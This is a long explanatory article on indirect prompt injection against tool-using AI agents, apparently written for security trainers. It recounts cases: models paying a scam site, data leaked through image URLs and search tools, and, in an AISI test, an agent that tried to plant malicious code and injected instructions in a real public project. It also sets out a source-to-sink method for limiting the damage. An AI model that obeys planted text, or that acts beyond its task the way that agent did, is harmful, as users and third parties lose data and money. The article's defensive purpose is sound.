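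A trainer can complete only the first part of a case for these pages. The site's owner or a commenter wrote the text, and a browsing tool would return it. The actions available to the agent depend on which agent visits. Neither Google nor Forcepoint documents an agent carrying out any of the instructions or reports a change to any agent in response.

In July 2026, the security company Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described a website that posed as the documentation for a Python library. Its owner had filled it with search terms so that developers or their agents would find it when looking for help with an error. The owner also used hidden text and machine-readable labels to claim that buying a $3 licence key would fix the error. The site, which made human visitors the same offer, accepted a card payment or a small amount of the cryptocurrency ether,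 and anyone who paid in ether received a fake key.

Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, gave it no spending limit, and ran it with 26 different language models in a sandbox where no real money was at risk. Four of the models, or about 15%, made the payment: two of Meta's Llama models, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The share could be different for agents on the web, since few developers would give an agent a payment tool with no spending limit. A limit might not have helped much, though. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the attacker may have kept the price low to stay within typical agent limits and avoid fraud alerts.

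There is no evidence that the site took money from a real agent. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amount the site requested, and Zscaler suspects that they came from earlier scams. Zscaler's products now detect the pages, but the company doesn't report changes to any of the four models.

Zscaler found a second site that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the site instructed models to treat it as DeBank's official address. When Zscaler asked the models which pages were trustworthy, all 26 avoided the fake if the real DeBank site was among the pages. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. A developer can supply a trusted reference, such as the real site, without changing the model.

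In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether AI agents could solve hacking challenges, with live internet access and some of the usual safety filters switched off. According to Willison's account of the institute's report, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 mistook a real public software project for part of its challenge and tried to get malicious code into it. Among other things, it hid an injected instruction in an issue, aimed at any coding agent that might process the project's bug reports. NVIDIA had demonstrated almost the same method a year earlier, but this time an AI agent wrote the text and the project was real. A person recognised the malware and publicly warned the others. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, the attempts caused no real-world harm.

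### OWASP's ranking and the missing incidents

The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes ranked lists of software risks, which many companies use to decide what to fix and what to teach. Its list for applications built on language models, published in August 2026, puts prompt injection first, as the earlier editions did. The category includes both direct and indirect injection.

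For this edition, OWASP compared its members' vote with recorded incidents for the first time. OWASP (2026) announced only that there were "thousands" of incidents, but Steve Wilson, the project's founder and co-chair, gave ReversingLabs the exact figures. The project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, and 6,639 of them (86%) had enough detail for its classifiers to sort. The vote counts for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

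Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. It ranks first because practitioners voted it there. Developers may therefore ask a trainer why the course is worth a day if the attack hardly ever happens.

OWASP attributes the low count to teams working hard to stop prompt injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach a public database. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) goes further and says the defences are working. Two results give this some support. Attacks in the email challenge failed 6,000 times, and Willison reports a test commissioned by Anthropic in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in Claude Code's automatic mode. He would, reasonably, like more independent confirmation of the second result.

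But a low incident count is not enough by itself to show that defences caused it. OWASP would also need to know how many attempts failed, and databases of known flaws and harms are a poor source for that. The explanation also fits badly with Wilson's own remark to ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Both claims could be true if developers were using safeguards outside the model to limit the damage, but the incident count doesn't measure that either.

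Poor detection would produce the same low number. The attack on ticket 4417 would leave nothing unusual in the shop's logs, so the shop might never find out unless the second customer complained and somebody traced the leak to its cause. Even then, a vulnerability database probably wouldn't include the attack, because such databases mostly list flaws in software that many organisations use, and the support agent belongs to one shop.

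If OWASP gave each record a single label, it will have counted some injections under other risks. EchoLeak, for example, began with an injected instruction and ended with a leak of confidential data, so it could count as prompt injection or as sensitive information disclosure, which is second on the list. It could even count as improper output handling, which, according to Invicti, now covers programs that automatically fetch outside content named in a model's answer. The number of records also doesn't show how many people were harmed, since EchoLeak has an entry in the public vulnerability records although Microsoft knows of no victim.

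A third possibility is that few agents have yet been worth attacking. Google points out that criminals weigh the resources an attack takes against its benefits, that indirect injection used to seem exotic and difficult, and that the AI systems attackers did compromise often couldn't carry out a malicious action reliably. The payment site that Zscaler found can earn money from an agent only if the agent both browses the web and pays for things. If this is the main reason, incidents should rise as companies give agents more tools, even if attackers get no better. OWASP's list has already moved in this direction, with excessive agency (giving a model more functions, permissions or freedom than it needs) rising from sixth place to third. Both the vote and the incidents supported the change.

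Of these explanations, low exposure fits the web findings best, because people who expected a good return would probably have put more effort into their attacks. But those findings cover only public pages, so they provide very little evidence about an attacker who sends one carefully written email to one company, where poor detection would matter most.

None of the reports described here documents a confirmed loss from an indirect injection since August 2026. Willison's posts on prompt injection from August to mid-September cover demonstrations, tests and the AISI accident, but no victim who lost money or data to an attacker's planted text. One developer's blog would not cover every loss, and a company that had suffered one might well not disclose it. A trainer can say that the attack works on real products and that people are trying it on the open web, but should not present it as a proven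 source of large losses. Engineers who know of no victims may dismiss the danger.

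## Why engineers overlook the threat

Few researchers have asked agent developers what they know about prompt injection. *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, from interviews in China with 28 independent agent developers about security and privacy. Only one developer mentioned prompt injection before the interviewer did.

### Interviews with 28 agent developers

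Independent developers start and publish their own products, alone or in small teams, without a client or an employer. Eighty people filled in a screening survey, and the researchers invited the 28 who had built at least one agent independently. They found 26 of the 28 through the Chinese social platforms Rednote and WeChat, and the other two through personal contacts. The participants' products served education, healthcare, finance and other fields. Only one participant had a background in security or privacy.

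The interviews took 40 minutes on average. Interviewers began with open questions about what could go wrong and named particular attacks only later. This order helps to separate the threats developers think of on their own from those they recognise only when prompted.

The developer who raised prompt injection unaided compared it to traditional attacks on databases. Eight of the 28 developers recognised that people might attack their agents with crafted prompts or similar methods, for example to extract stored knowledge or copy the developer's own prompts. Another participant had learned to counter prompt injections in company training. These details support a weaker claim than Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that developers are blind to prompt injection. The researchers don't report how many developers recognised the attack once the interviewer had described it.

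The developers tended to worry more about what their agents might say, such as false statements or content unsuitable for children, than about attackers. Ten held someone else responsible for security, usually the platform or the model provider. One said of faults on a platform or cloud service, "that's their problems and responsibilities". Nine postponed security work until their product had grown or faced a definite threat. These counts cover security and privacy in general, so they don't measure how many developers neglect prompt injection.

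In every prompt attack quoted in the paper, the attacker is a user. One developer described a livestream viewer who made a digital presenter meow like a cat by typing a comment. None of the quotations describes hostile text in an email or a web page, but the interviewers hadn't asked for such a case. Their question about prompt injection mentioned "carefully crafted malicious inputs" without suggesting that an input might come from a tool, so a developer could have answered it well while thinking only of a chat box.

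The paper also doesn't list each product's tools. Some of the 28 agents may have read only what their users typed, in which case their developers were right to picture the user as the attacker. The study therefore can't show how many developers of a product like the support agent would miss the attack in ticket 4417.

The participants volunteered, so they may take more interest in their work than most developers do, and they described their own habits from memory. The screening excluded people who built agents for companies, although they are the most likely audience for a training course. Recruitment ran from May to July and the paper appeared at the start of June 2026, so the interviews must date from 2025 or earlier.

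Developers elsewhere may know more. Zhang and colleagues contrast their findings with *"We are not future-ready"* (2025), a study of AI developers in Europe by Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues. According to Zhang and colleagues, the European developers were aware of advanced risks but struggled to act on them. Another warning would do little for such developers, who would need methods they could apply at work. However, the study was about privacy risks, and the concerns it found often related to the misuse of data, so it doesn't show that its participants knew about indirect injection.

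The contrast may also be less sharp than it looks. Zhang and colleagues credit people who work on machine learning with broad awareness of threats in one part of their paper but describe the same group's awareness as low in another, citing some of the same studies both times.

### What developers write in public

Forum posts and bug reports provide a much larger sample, and developers write them for their own purposes rather than for a researcher. In *What Challenges Do Developers Face in AI Agent Systems?*, Asgari, Panichella and colleagues (2025) collected 3,191 questions about agents from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and 64,098 issues from 18 agent projects on GitHub. They used topic modelling, a statistical method that groups texts by the words they share, and checked samples of the results by hand.

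The method produced seven topics for Stack Overflow and 13 for GitHub, none named for security. The largest Stack Overflow topic, with 21.9% of the questions, is about installing software and resolving version conflicts. The GitHub topic closest to security covers guardrails, templates and validation rules. Its name, "Policy & Template Enforcement Friction", suggests that developers often report such controls as obstacles.

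Tool outputs appear in these discussions as a reliability problem. In one example from Asgari and colleagues, malformed tool outputs repeatedly break an agent's run. A developer with this problem will look closely at what the tool returned, but only to check its format. The hostile paragraph in ticket 4417 is well-formed text and would pass that check.

The absence of a security topic suggests that security isn't among the main things agent developers ask for help with. Some may still ask about it. Topic modelling sorts thousands of texts into a few broad groups, so a few dozen questions about security could be absorbed into a larger group.

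In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) looked only at discussions of security. They trained a classifier to find these discussions on GitHub and on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, which brought their collection to 312,868 posts. They read a sample of 753 posts, of which 7.57% reported problems with model inputs and prompts, including prompt injection, and 34.53% reported compatibility problems, such as crashes caused by mismatched software.

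Part of that difference comes from Nguyen and colleagues' definition of security, which includes accidental failures. Another part probably comes from how people find faults. A crash produces an error message that a developer can paste into a bug report, but a successful injection may produce only a normal-looking email, so bug reports would contain few injections even if developers were alert to them. The sample also started from AI models and the code linked to them, so agents make up only part of it.

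Developers who did raise the problem often got little help. Fixes for model problems, such as a different prompt format or a content filter, appeared in only 4.25% of the sampled posts. In one discussion, people reported that misspelled words could get past a prompt injection detector. After reading a few such threads, an engineer might reasonably return to working on bugs with known fixes.

People who use AI coding tools also seem to associate prompt injection with the person typing the prompt. *Security Concerns in Generative AI Coding Assistants* (Díaz Ferreyra, Gurupathi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 383 comments about GitHub Copilot from June 2021 to March 2025. The comments mentioned prompt injection less often than data poisoning, and described it as a way to trick Copilot into bypassing its guardrails. The comparison is rough because the researchers kept only Reddit comments that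 used at least one of six words, including "privacy", "leak" and "security", which would have excluded any comment about prompt injection that used none of them.

The comments on data poisoning are more encouraging for a trainer. The commenters imagined strangers planting malicious code in public repositories for Copilot to learn from, so they already understood that a stranger's text can change how an AI tool behaves. They would only need to extend that idea from training data to the text an agent reads while it works.

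System prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, are evidence of what developers thought worth writing down. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) analysed 407 system prompts from 62 vendors. About 58% of the words they classified dealt with tools and how to use them. Only 0.2% dealt explicitly with injection, for instance by marking off content that the model should not obey.

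In a smaller selection covering all 62 vendors, 35 used at least one wording that Patsakis and colleagues count as a defence against injection. Most of the 35 only told the model to keep its instructions secret, which guards against a curious user but not a hostile email. Seven vendors, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, combined three or more techniques, such as ranking the sources of instructions and telling the model to ignore instructions embedded in content.

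These figures are approximate. Most of the prompts are unverified leaks or reconstructions, and the classifier was right on 35 of the 48 passages checked. One short sentence can matter more than a thousand words about file formats. A vendor may also enforce its limits in the harness, where a study of prompts can't detect them.

Two prompts in the collection suggest that developers notice the threat when their product's main job is to read text written by strangers. The prompts for Anthropic's Chrome extension and Perplexity's browser assistant both include instructions to treat web pages and emails as untrusted, and both list typical forms of injection. The support agent's developers may see their own product as a database lookup followed by an email.

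### Possible explanations

None of these studies was designed to find out why developers miss indirect injection, so most explanations are inferences, and some are better supported than others.

Developers may overlook the attack because they assume the attacker is the user. The interviews, the Copilot comments and the emphasis on secrecy in system prompts all fit this explanation, but it remains an inference because none of the studies asked developers to list who might attack their agent and counted the answers. The assumption is a sensible one to have learned, since much hostile input in ordinary web software comes from visitors filling in forms, and some chat products take input only from the user.

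A hostile web page can affect any agent that reads it, however few people use that agent. Yet some of the developers Zhang and colleagues interviewed considered security largely unnecessary for a product with few users. They may have thought this because they assumed that attackers are users, which would mean a small product has few attackers.

Engineers may also overlook the threat because a tool call looks like a function call, and programmers are used to relying on what functions return. They may check for an error or a wrong data type, but they rarely check whether the returned text contains an instruction, because ordinary code doesn't act on the meaning of a sentence. If a complaint contains an instruction to send another customer's address, a conventional helpdesk program only displays the text. An AI support agent may load the complaint with the same line of code, but it then passes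 the text to a model that can look up the address and send it.

This explanation is entirely an inference. The questions about malformed tool outputs fit it, but developers would ask them even if they were suspicious of what their tools return. Many web programmers have also learned not to trust text from a database when they display it, so the habit of trusting it isn't universal. A trainer could test the explanation by giving engineers the code of a small agent and asking them to mark every value that a stranger could have written.

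The best-measured explanation is that developers expect the platform to handle security. Besides the ten who placed responsibility elsewhere, six of the 28 said they had not added protections on their own servers because they assumed that reputable services were secure. Twenty-one rarely read formal documents such as privacy policies before connecting an outside service. Zhang and colleagues cite Naji and colleagues (2025), who found that product managers similarly expected security experts or developers to handle security requirements. None of these findings is specifically about injection.

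Engineers have some reason to rely on the platform, because companies that make models train them to resist injection, and the 6,000 failed emails in the challenge that Willison described suggest that the training helps. But only the shop knows which customer's record the person who filed a ticket is entitled to see, and the Model Context Protocol leaves enforcement to whoever builds the harness.

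Developers may also have learned from demonstrations that contain no hostile data. In OpenAI's example about the weather in Paris, for instance, no attacker supplies the weather data. A developer who follows such an example will probably test the finished agent on a few tickets written by colleagues, and the agent will pass. Zhang and colleagues found that their participants consistently left out formal risk assessments and automated security tests. The researchers recommend that platforms provide simulated email services containing hidden hostile instructions, so that developers can see their own agents fail.

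That recommendation makes sense if tools return harmless text in most learning material, but Zhang and colleagues didn't survey the material. David C notes that many but not all courses on building AI systems include a module on prompt injection, but he gives no figures. The explanation is therefore an inference, though someone could check it fairly easily by counting the tutorials in which a tool returns hostile text.

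Some engineers know about the threat and still do nothing about it. Nine of the 28 developers said they lacked time, money or computing power for security work. An engineer might also notice how few incidents OWASP recorded and decide to work on something else. Someone who already understands the attack would be more likely to change priorities after seeing what it could do to their company's own agent than after hearing another explanation.

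### The comparison with SQL injection

Engineers who have heard of prompt injection often understand it by analogy with SQL injection, as the one developer in the Chinese interviews apparently did. David C, technical director for platforms research at the National Cyber Security Centre, has the impression from conversations that many security professionals with web application experience also assume the two attacks are conceptually similar. He calls the comparison dangerous because SQL injection has a complete fix, and people expect prompt injection to have one too.

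The remedy for SQL injection is the parameterised query. When the support agent's get_customer tool looks people up by surname, the developer writes the database command with a placeholder for the surname and sends the surname separately. If somebody enters database syntax as a surname, the database searches for a customer with that name and finds nobody.

As David C explains, the database can then never interpret the input as an instruction, whatever it contains. The developer doesn't have to predict the attack or recognise hostile wording. Another engineer can read the code to confirm that the protection is in place.

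A language model has no equivalent of the placeholder, because it reads the ticket and the shop's instructions as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark the ticket as data or train the model to rank instructions, but David C describes such methods as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't inherently make one.

| | Parameterised query | An agent's context |
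|---|---|---|
| Where the developer's instructions go | Into a command with a placeholder | Into the same sequence as all the other text |
| Where a stranger's text goes | Into a separate value | Into that sequence, usually inside a labelled block |
| What happens to a hostile instruction | The database stores it or searches for it | The model uses it to work out the next step, and may follow it |
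| What the protection achieves | The text cannot become a command | The model is less likely to follow the text |
| How an engineer can check the protection | By reading the code | By running many tests, which can't cover every wording |

SQL injection and prompt injection can affect the same tool. If read_ticket fetches tickets with a parameterised query, it is safe from SQL injection through the ticket number, but it will still return the hostile paragraph in ticket 4417 exactly as the attacker wrote it. An engineer who ticks off "injection" on a review checklist after confirming that every query is parameterised has protected the database but left the model exposed.

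Engineers who expect a complete fix may also spend their effort badly, by removing suspicious phrases from the tickets or buying a product that is supposed to stop prompt injection. David C warns that an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways, and advises caution about any product whose maker claims to stop the attack. He wants the people responsible for a system to accept that some risk will remain. If they can't tolerate that risk, he says, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

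The comparison with SQL injection is still useful in a course. Web engineers already know that it is dangerous for a program to treat a stranger's data as instructions, and David C points out that the same confusion causes several other well-known attacks. They are also used to asking which fields a visitor can write in. They should quickly grasp David C's example of prompt injection, in which a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs and an applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it. The trainer could then ask the engineers to write a parameterised query for that CV. They won't be able to, because the model has to read the CV to score it.

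People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but by David C's account it peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL databases and few had protected themselves. A decade of breaches led to safer defaults, and the attack is now rare on websites. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their applications. They can't count on safer defaults to end it, because the defaults for databases relied on a complete fix, and prompt injection has no known equivalent. He therefore prefers to compare a model to a confused deputy, whose mistakes a developer can limit but not rule out.

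### Knowledge or attention

An engineer can know about a flaw and still fail to look for it. Danilova and colleagues (2021) studied freelance developers who reviewed code for storing passwords. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the freelancers failed to identify vulnerabilities unless the client explicitly prompted them. A prompt doesn't teach anyone how to store a password, so some probably already had the knowledge and hadn't applied it. Others may have looked up the answer once they knew security mattered to the client.

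Other programmers do lack the knowledge. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study by Naiakshina and colleagues (2019), in which freelancers used outdated methods to store passwords and had a wider range of misconceptions than students. If programmers have both problems with password storage, a much older subject, trainers should expect both with indirect injection.

The Chinese interviews also show signs of both missing knowledge and inattention. Eleven of the 28 developers remained unaware of certain attacks on models even after the interviewer had named them, which looks like missing knowledge, though the paper's examples for this count don't include prompt injection. One developer raised prompt injection, while eight recognised that such attacks were possible, and this gap looks more like a problem of attention.

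Another participant recognised only half of the threat. He kept database passwords in a file on his own machine and worried that the agent might read the file if it couldn't finish a task any other way. He understood that an agent can misuse access nobody meant it to use, but he described this as something the agent would do by itself. Someone could have helped him see the other half by asking who else might cause the agent to open the file.

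The engineers David C describes know about prompt injection and pay attention to it, but they misunderstand it. A reminder to check for injection could make matters worse by leading them to recheck their database queries.

Each problem needs its own kind of training. Engineers who don't know about the attack need to follow a case like ticket 4417 step by step, from the text of the ticket to the email that leaks the data. Those who know about the attack but don't think of it need a reminder when they design or review an agent, such as a standard question about who could have written each tool's output. Engineers who rely on the comparison with SQL injection need to see their usual remedy fail, as it does when a parameterised read_ticket returns the hostile paragraph.

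A trainer can find out which problem a group has by moving from general to specific questions, as in the Chinese interviews. The trainer first shows the engineers the support agent's four tools and asks what could go wrong, then asks who can write the text that read_ticket returns, and then repeats the first question. Engineers who find the attack only after the second question had the knowledge but weren't using it. Engineers who still don't find it need the explanation, and those who find it but propose to clean the tickets are probably thinking of SQL injection.

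None of the studies described here asked such questions of engineers who build tool-using agents at a company. Among those engineers, inattention is probably a larger problem than lack of knowledge. Prompt injection is first on OWASP's list and many courses mention it, so most of them have had a chance to hear of it, but nothing in a line of code that calls read_ticket reminds them of it. If engineers still find nothing after the second question, their trainer should assume that they lack the knowledge and start by explaining how the attack works.

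## How to trace untrusted text through an agent

Engineers are less likely to overlook the author of a ticket if they ask who wrote it in every design review. Programmers already have a suitable routine in taint analysis, which follows outside data through a program to see whether it can reach a dangerous operation. A source is the place where the data enters, and a sink is the dangerous operation.

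A source is a tool output through which untrusted text enters the agent's context. Text is untrusted if someone other than the user or the developer could have written or altered it. A sink is an agent action that an attacker could profit from, such as sending data or spending money. Lecture slides on agent security from UT Austin use these terms and credit the framing to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), which reports that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering. An engineer can list the places where a persuasive sentence could enter and the damage it could do, even though it's impossible to list every such sentence in advance.

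The procedure has seven steps.

1. List every tool output, including the errors.
2. For each part of each output, write down who could have written or changed it.
3. List the sinks.
4. Draw a path from every source to every sink.
5. For each path, assume that the model obeys the attacker, and write down the worst result.
6. Cut the path, or limit the damage it can do.
7. Repeat the procedure whenever someone adds or changes a tool.

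Step 4 is necessary because an agent's model takes its whole context as input when it generates each call, so any source can affect any later sink unless the harness prevents it. An agent with m sources and n sinks therefore starts with m × n paths. That may be more than a programmer expects, because data in an ordinary program goes only where the code sends it, and many sources never reach a given sink.

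Engineers also can't rule out a path by searching the agent's outgoing messages for the attacker's words. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that agents paraphrase, summarise and translate what they read. Untrusted text can also decide which tool the agent uses without leaving a trace in the call. For example, an agent might run a particular tool only if an email mentions that something is urgent.

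### Finding the sources

A developer who reads only the code may miss some tool outputs. According to *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026), agent frameworks often hide the relevant connections behind plugins, handoffs between agents and functions that the program registers at runtime. A safer method is to print everything the model received during a few typical runs, then add the outputs that appear only when something goes wrong. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that every tool declare its scope, inputs, outputs, side effects and risk level. A team could record what it finds in those declarations.

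A single tool output can contain text from several sources. When read_ticket returns a ticket, the shop's software has supplied the number and the time, while the customer has supplied the subject line, the complaint and the names of any attached files. Engineers usually remember the complaint, but they are more likely to forget the sources in this table.

| Forgotten source | Who could have written it | How it could reach a support agent |
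|---|---|---|
| Database fields | Customers, through account and order forms | get_customer returns a delivery note that a customer typed |
| Error messages | Whoever supplied the faulty value, or whoever runs the outside service | send_email returns the explanation that a recipient's mail server gave for rejecting a message |
| File names and titles | Whoever uploaded the file or opened the ticket | read_ticket lists the attachments |
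| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the tool's server | The harness puts a helpdesk company's description of read_ticket into every context |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose text the agent has read before | The harness adds a note based on last month's tickets |
| Other agents' replies | Anyone whose text the other agent has read | A translation agent returns an English version of a foreign ticket |

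Researchers have used some of these sources to attack real products. ForcedLeak, which Sasi Levi and Noma Security reported in 2025, began in a web form that companies use to collect sales enquiries. Salesforce's software stored each enquiry as a record in the company's database. Willison (2026) recounts in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that an employee only had to ask Salesforce's agent about the hostile record. The agent then put the email addresses of the company's sales leads into the web address of an image, much as Copilot did in EchoLeak.

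Short fields can carry an attack too. *Clinejection* (Willison, March 2026) describes Adnan Khan's attack on the project behind Cline, a coding agent. The project had an AI system read new GitHub issues to sort them, and the attack started in the title of one issue.

Stored memory and replies from other agents are easy to mislabel as trusted because a model that the company runs wrote them. A summary of a hostile ticket may still contain the attacker's instruction, so engineers should trust a model's output no more than the least trusted text that went into it.

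### Finding the sinks

In *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (2026), the defender lists the sinks in advance by tool name, so nothing that happens during a run can change what counts as a sink. This is a sensible precaution, but the list is only as accurate as the engineer's knowledge of what each tool does, and a tool's name can mislead.

A search tool can send data out, even though most people would consider it a way of reading. In September 2025, Abi Raghuram showed that hidden text in a PDF could make Notion's agent collect a company's client list, put it in a web address and pass that address to its search tool. The attacker's server could then record the data from the request. A reviewer would have caught this by asking what leaves the system when the tool runs and who can see it.

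Some sinks have no outside effect at first. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) searches agents' code for paths to dangerous functions. Its list of sinks includes web requests and unpacking archives, but also writing a later prompt and the general mechanism an agent uses to call other tools. Text that reaches a later prompt can restart the attack, perhaps in an agent with more powerful tools.

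### The support agent, path by path

Suppose the shop wrote all four of the support agent's tools itself, gave the agent no memory, and made send_email and issue_refund return only "done" or "failed". The remaining sources are the tickets and the fields in a customer's record that customers fill in themselves. The sinks are send_email and issue_refund. The agent's report to the employee could be a third sink if it loaded images from the web, but the shop displays it as plain text.

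Hostile text in a customer's record can affect someone other than the person who wrote it. Customers normally write in their own records, but suppose the shop lets people send gifts and stores the gift message in the recipient's record. An attacker can then write in a stranger's record by sending them a cheap present.

| Path | Worst result if the model obeys | Limit that the harness enforces |
|---|---|---|
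| Ticket to email | The ticket's author receives other customers' records | Look up only the ticket's author, and write only to that person |
| Ticket to refund | The ticket's author receives money the shop doesn't owe | Refund only that person's own orders, up to a cap |
| Record field to email | The sender of a gift receives the recipient's record | Write only to the ticket's author |
| Record field to refund | The sender of a gift receives money the shop doesn't owe | Refund only the ticket author's orders, up to a cap |

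Many developers would start by making the harness send every email to the ticket's author, whatever address the model supplies. This stops the attack through the gift message, because the gift recipient's details can no longer go to the gift's sender.

The new rule doesn't stop the attack in ticket 4417, because the attacker opened that ticket. The agent looks up the second customer and writes the record into an email, and the harness delivers it to the ticket's author, as the rule requires. The shop must therefore also limit get_customer to the record of the person who opened the ticket. It needs both limits, because with only the limit on look-ups, the agent could still send an honest customer's record to whoever wrote the gift message.

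Both limits must also use the same verified identity. If the ticket form accepts any name and a separate reply address, an attacker can enter the victim's name with the attacker's own address. The harness would then look up the victim's record and write to the attacker without breaking either limit. It should take the identity from the account that was logged in when the ticket arrived, and use that account's record and email address.

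The missing check on look-ups is an old flaw, familiar to web developers. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) includes it among the classic vulnerabilities that attackers can now reach through a language model, and argues that the model usually doesn't create such flaws. The National Cyber Security Centre advises that a model should have no more privileges than the parties interacting with it, as reported in Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. This advice leads to the same limit on get_customer if the team applies it to the ticket's author, whose words the model is reading. A team that considered only the shop's employee, who may look up anyone, would leave get_customer as it was.

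The email paths can still cause harm. A gift message could make the agent write something false or abusive to the recipient in the shop's name, or include a link to a fraudulent site. A ticket's author could also obtain any private staff notes in their own record. The shop would have to restrict what the emails can contain or accept these risks.

### Putting a limit on the refunds

Limits based on identity help less with refunds, because the harness can't use identity to distinguish a dishonest customer who asks for money back on a real order from an honest one. Only the facts of the case distinguish them. The shop can still set a limit on how much it could lose.

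In this illustration, the shop receives 200 tickets a day, and the harness lets the agent refund at most 50 dollars per ticket. On the worst day, every ticket is hostile and the model obeys all of them, so the shop loses 200 × 50 = 10,000 dollars. If the shop also caps the agent's total refunds at 500 dollars a day and has an employee handle every refund after that, the worst day costs 500 dollars.

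With N tickets a day, a cap of c per ticket and a daily cap of D, the most the agent can lose in a day is:

L = min(N × c, D)

The daily cap is worth having even if 200 hostile tickets seem far-fetched, because anyone can submit tickets and so the attacker has some control over N. If 1,000 tickets arrived in a day, the maximum loss would be 50,000 dollars without the cap and 500 with it. The loss can also grow the longer an attack goes unnoticed. At 200 tickets a day, a week-long attack could cost up to 70,000 dollars without the cap and 3,500 with it.

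For the calculation to hold, the 50-dollar cap must apply to the ticket's total, because a cap on each call would let the agent refund 50 dollars several times. The harness must also store the daily total outside the agent's context and carry it across all the agent's sessions, because a total that reset with each session would not limit the day's refunds.

Honest refunds count towards the cap too, so a shop that normally owes its customers 2,000 dollars a day would have to leave most refunds to its staff. An attacker could also use up the day's allowance and make everyone else wait. Whoever is responsible for the shop's money therefore has to choose a cap that the shop can afford to lose and that still leaves the agent useful.

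A cap makes less sense for customer records, because the shop can replace 500 dollars but can't retrieve a home address once a stranger has it. It is better to block that path entirely than to limit what passes through it.

### When the provider is the attacker

Suppose the shop now gives the support agent a fifth tool, a catalogue search, so that the agent can suggest a replacement for a broken kettle. Suppliers write the product descriptions. Step 7 applies, and the new source adds two paths, one to each sink.

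None of the limits does much to block the path from the catalogue to an email. If a supplier's description pushes the agent to recommend that supplier's kettle, the supplier gains a sale through an email that goes to the right customer, contains only that customer's data and spends nothing from the refund allowance.

Wang and colleagues studied this attack in experiments with hostile product pages. The provider knows nothing about the user, so its text contains only general directions. The agent has to work out what the user needs from notes and preferences it is allowed to read, and connect those needs to the product.

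Much of the hostile text's effect comes from making the promotion personal. In the test environment where the text worked best, it raised average approval from 9.5% to 86.9%. In the same environment, with GPT-5 as both assistant and user, directions that only promoted the product got 43.8% approval. Approval was 79.9% when the directions also told the agent to relate the product to the user's situation, and 34.0% when they told it to offer future help instead.

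When shown a sample of saved proposals again, the simulated users approved 90.7% of those that matched their actual requirements and none of the mismatched ones, however long the text. The provider's product also did worse when it was openly inferior to its rivals. The proposals worked because they were largely true, which makes this path hard to judge. A reviewer who checked the email about the kettle would find accurate facts and a customer who freely chose to buy.

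The sink in this attack is advice that somebody will act on, so an engineer who lists only tool calls that move data or money will miss it. In step 5, the engineer also has to test whether the agent would have made the recommendation without the supplier's text, rather than whether the recommendation is false. Ordinary code can limit the path by choosing the replacement from prices and measurements, so that the model only writes the email.

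A company that runs one of the agent's tools has more power than the provider Wang and colleagues describe, because it could alter everything the tool returns, including the entries about competitors.

### Two quick checks

Tracing an agent with many tools takes time, and a team may want to know in the first design meeting whether an idea is dangerous. Teams commonly use two short checks for this.

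Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, checks whether an agent has three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. An attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into sending out private data, and Willison considers removing one of them the only reliable protection. He wrote the post partly for people who combine MCP tools from different makers, because no single maker sees the combination. A single server can also provide all three. GitHub's own MCP server could read private code and public issues, which anyone can write, and it could publish what it found in a pull request.

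The check would miss a simpler version of the support agent that reads tickets and issues refunds but can't access customer records or email. An attacker couldn't use this agent to steal private data, but could still take the shop's money by writing a ticket that makes it issue a refund. Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* that the trifecta covers only data theft.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and covers more kinds of harm. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within one session:

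- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the developers need another reliable way to validate them.

The refund agent fails this test if the team counts the payment system as sensitive, which is easy to overlook. Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", and Willison objected that untrusted input combined with the power to change things can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B was meant to include any sensitive system, so an agent without B could change only things that don't matter, such as those in an isolated test environment. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

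The Rule of Two would miss the risk in an adviser that reads suppliers' pages and customers' purchase histories and recommends products to the shop's staff, but can't send or change anything. The adviser passes because it has A and B without C, and it passes the trifecta check because it can't communicate externally. A supplier could still steer its recommendations, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Meta says the rule isn't sufficient against less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an answer, but a bad recommendation is more serious the more the staff spend because of it.

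| Design | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full support agent | All three conditions | All three properties | Customer records and refunds |
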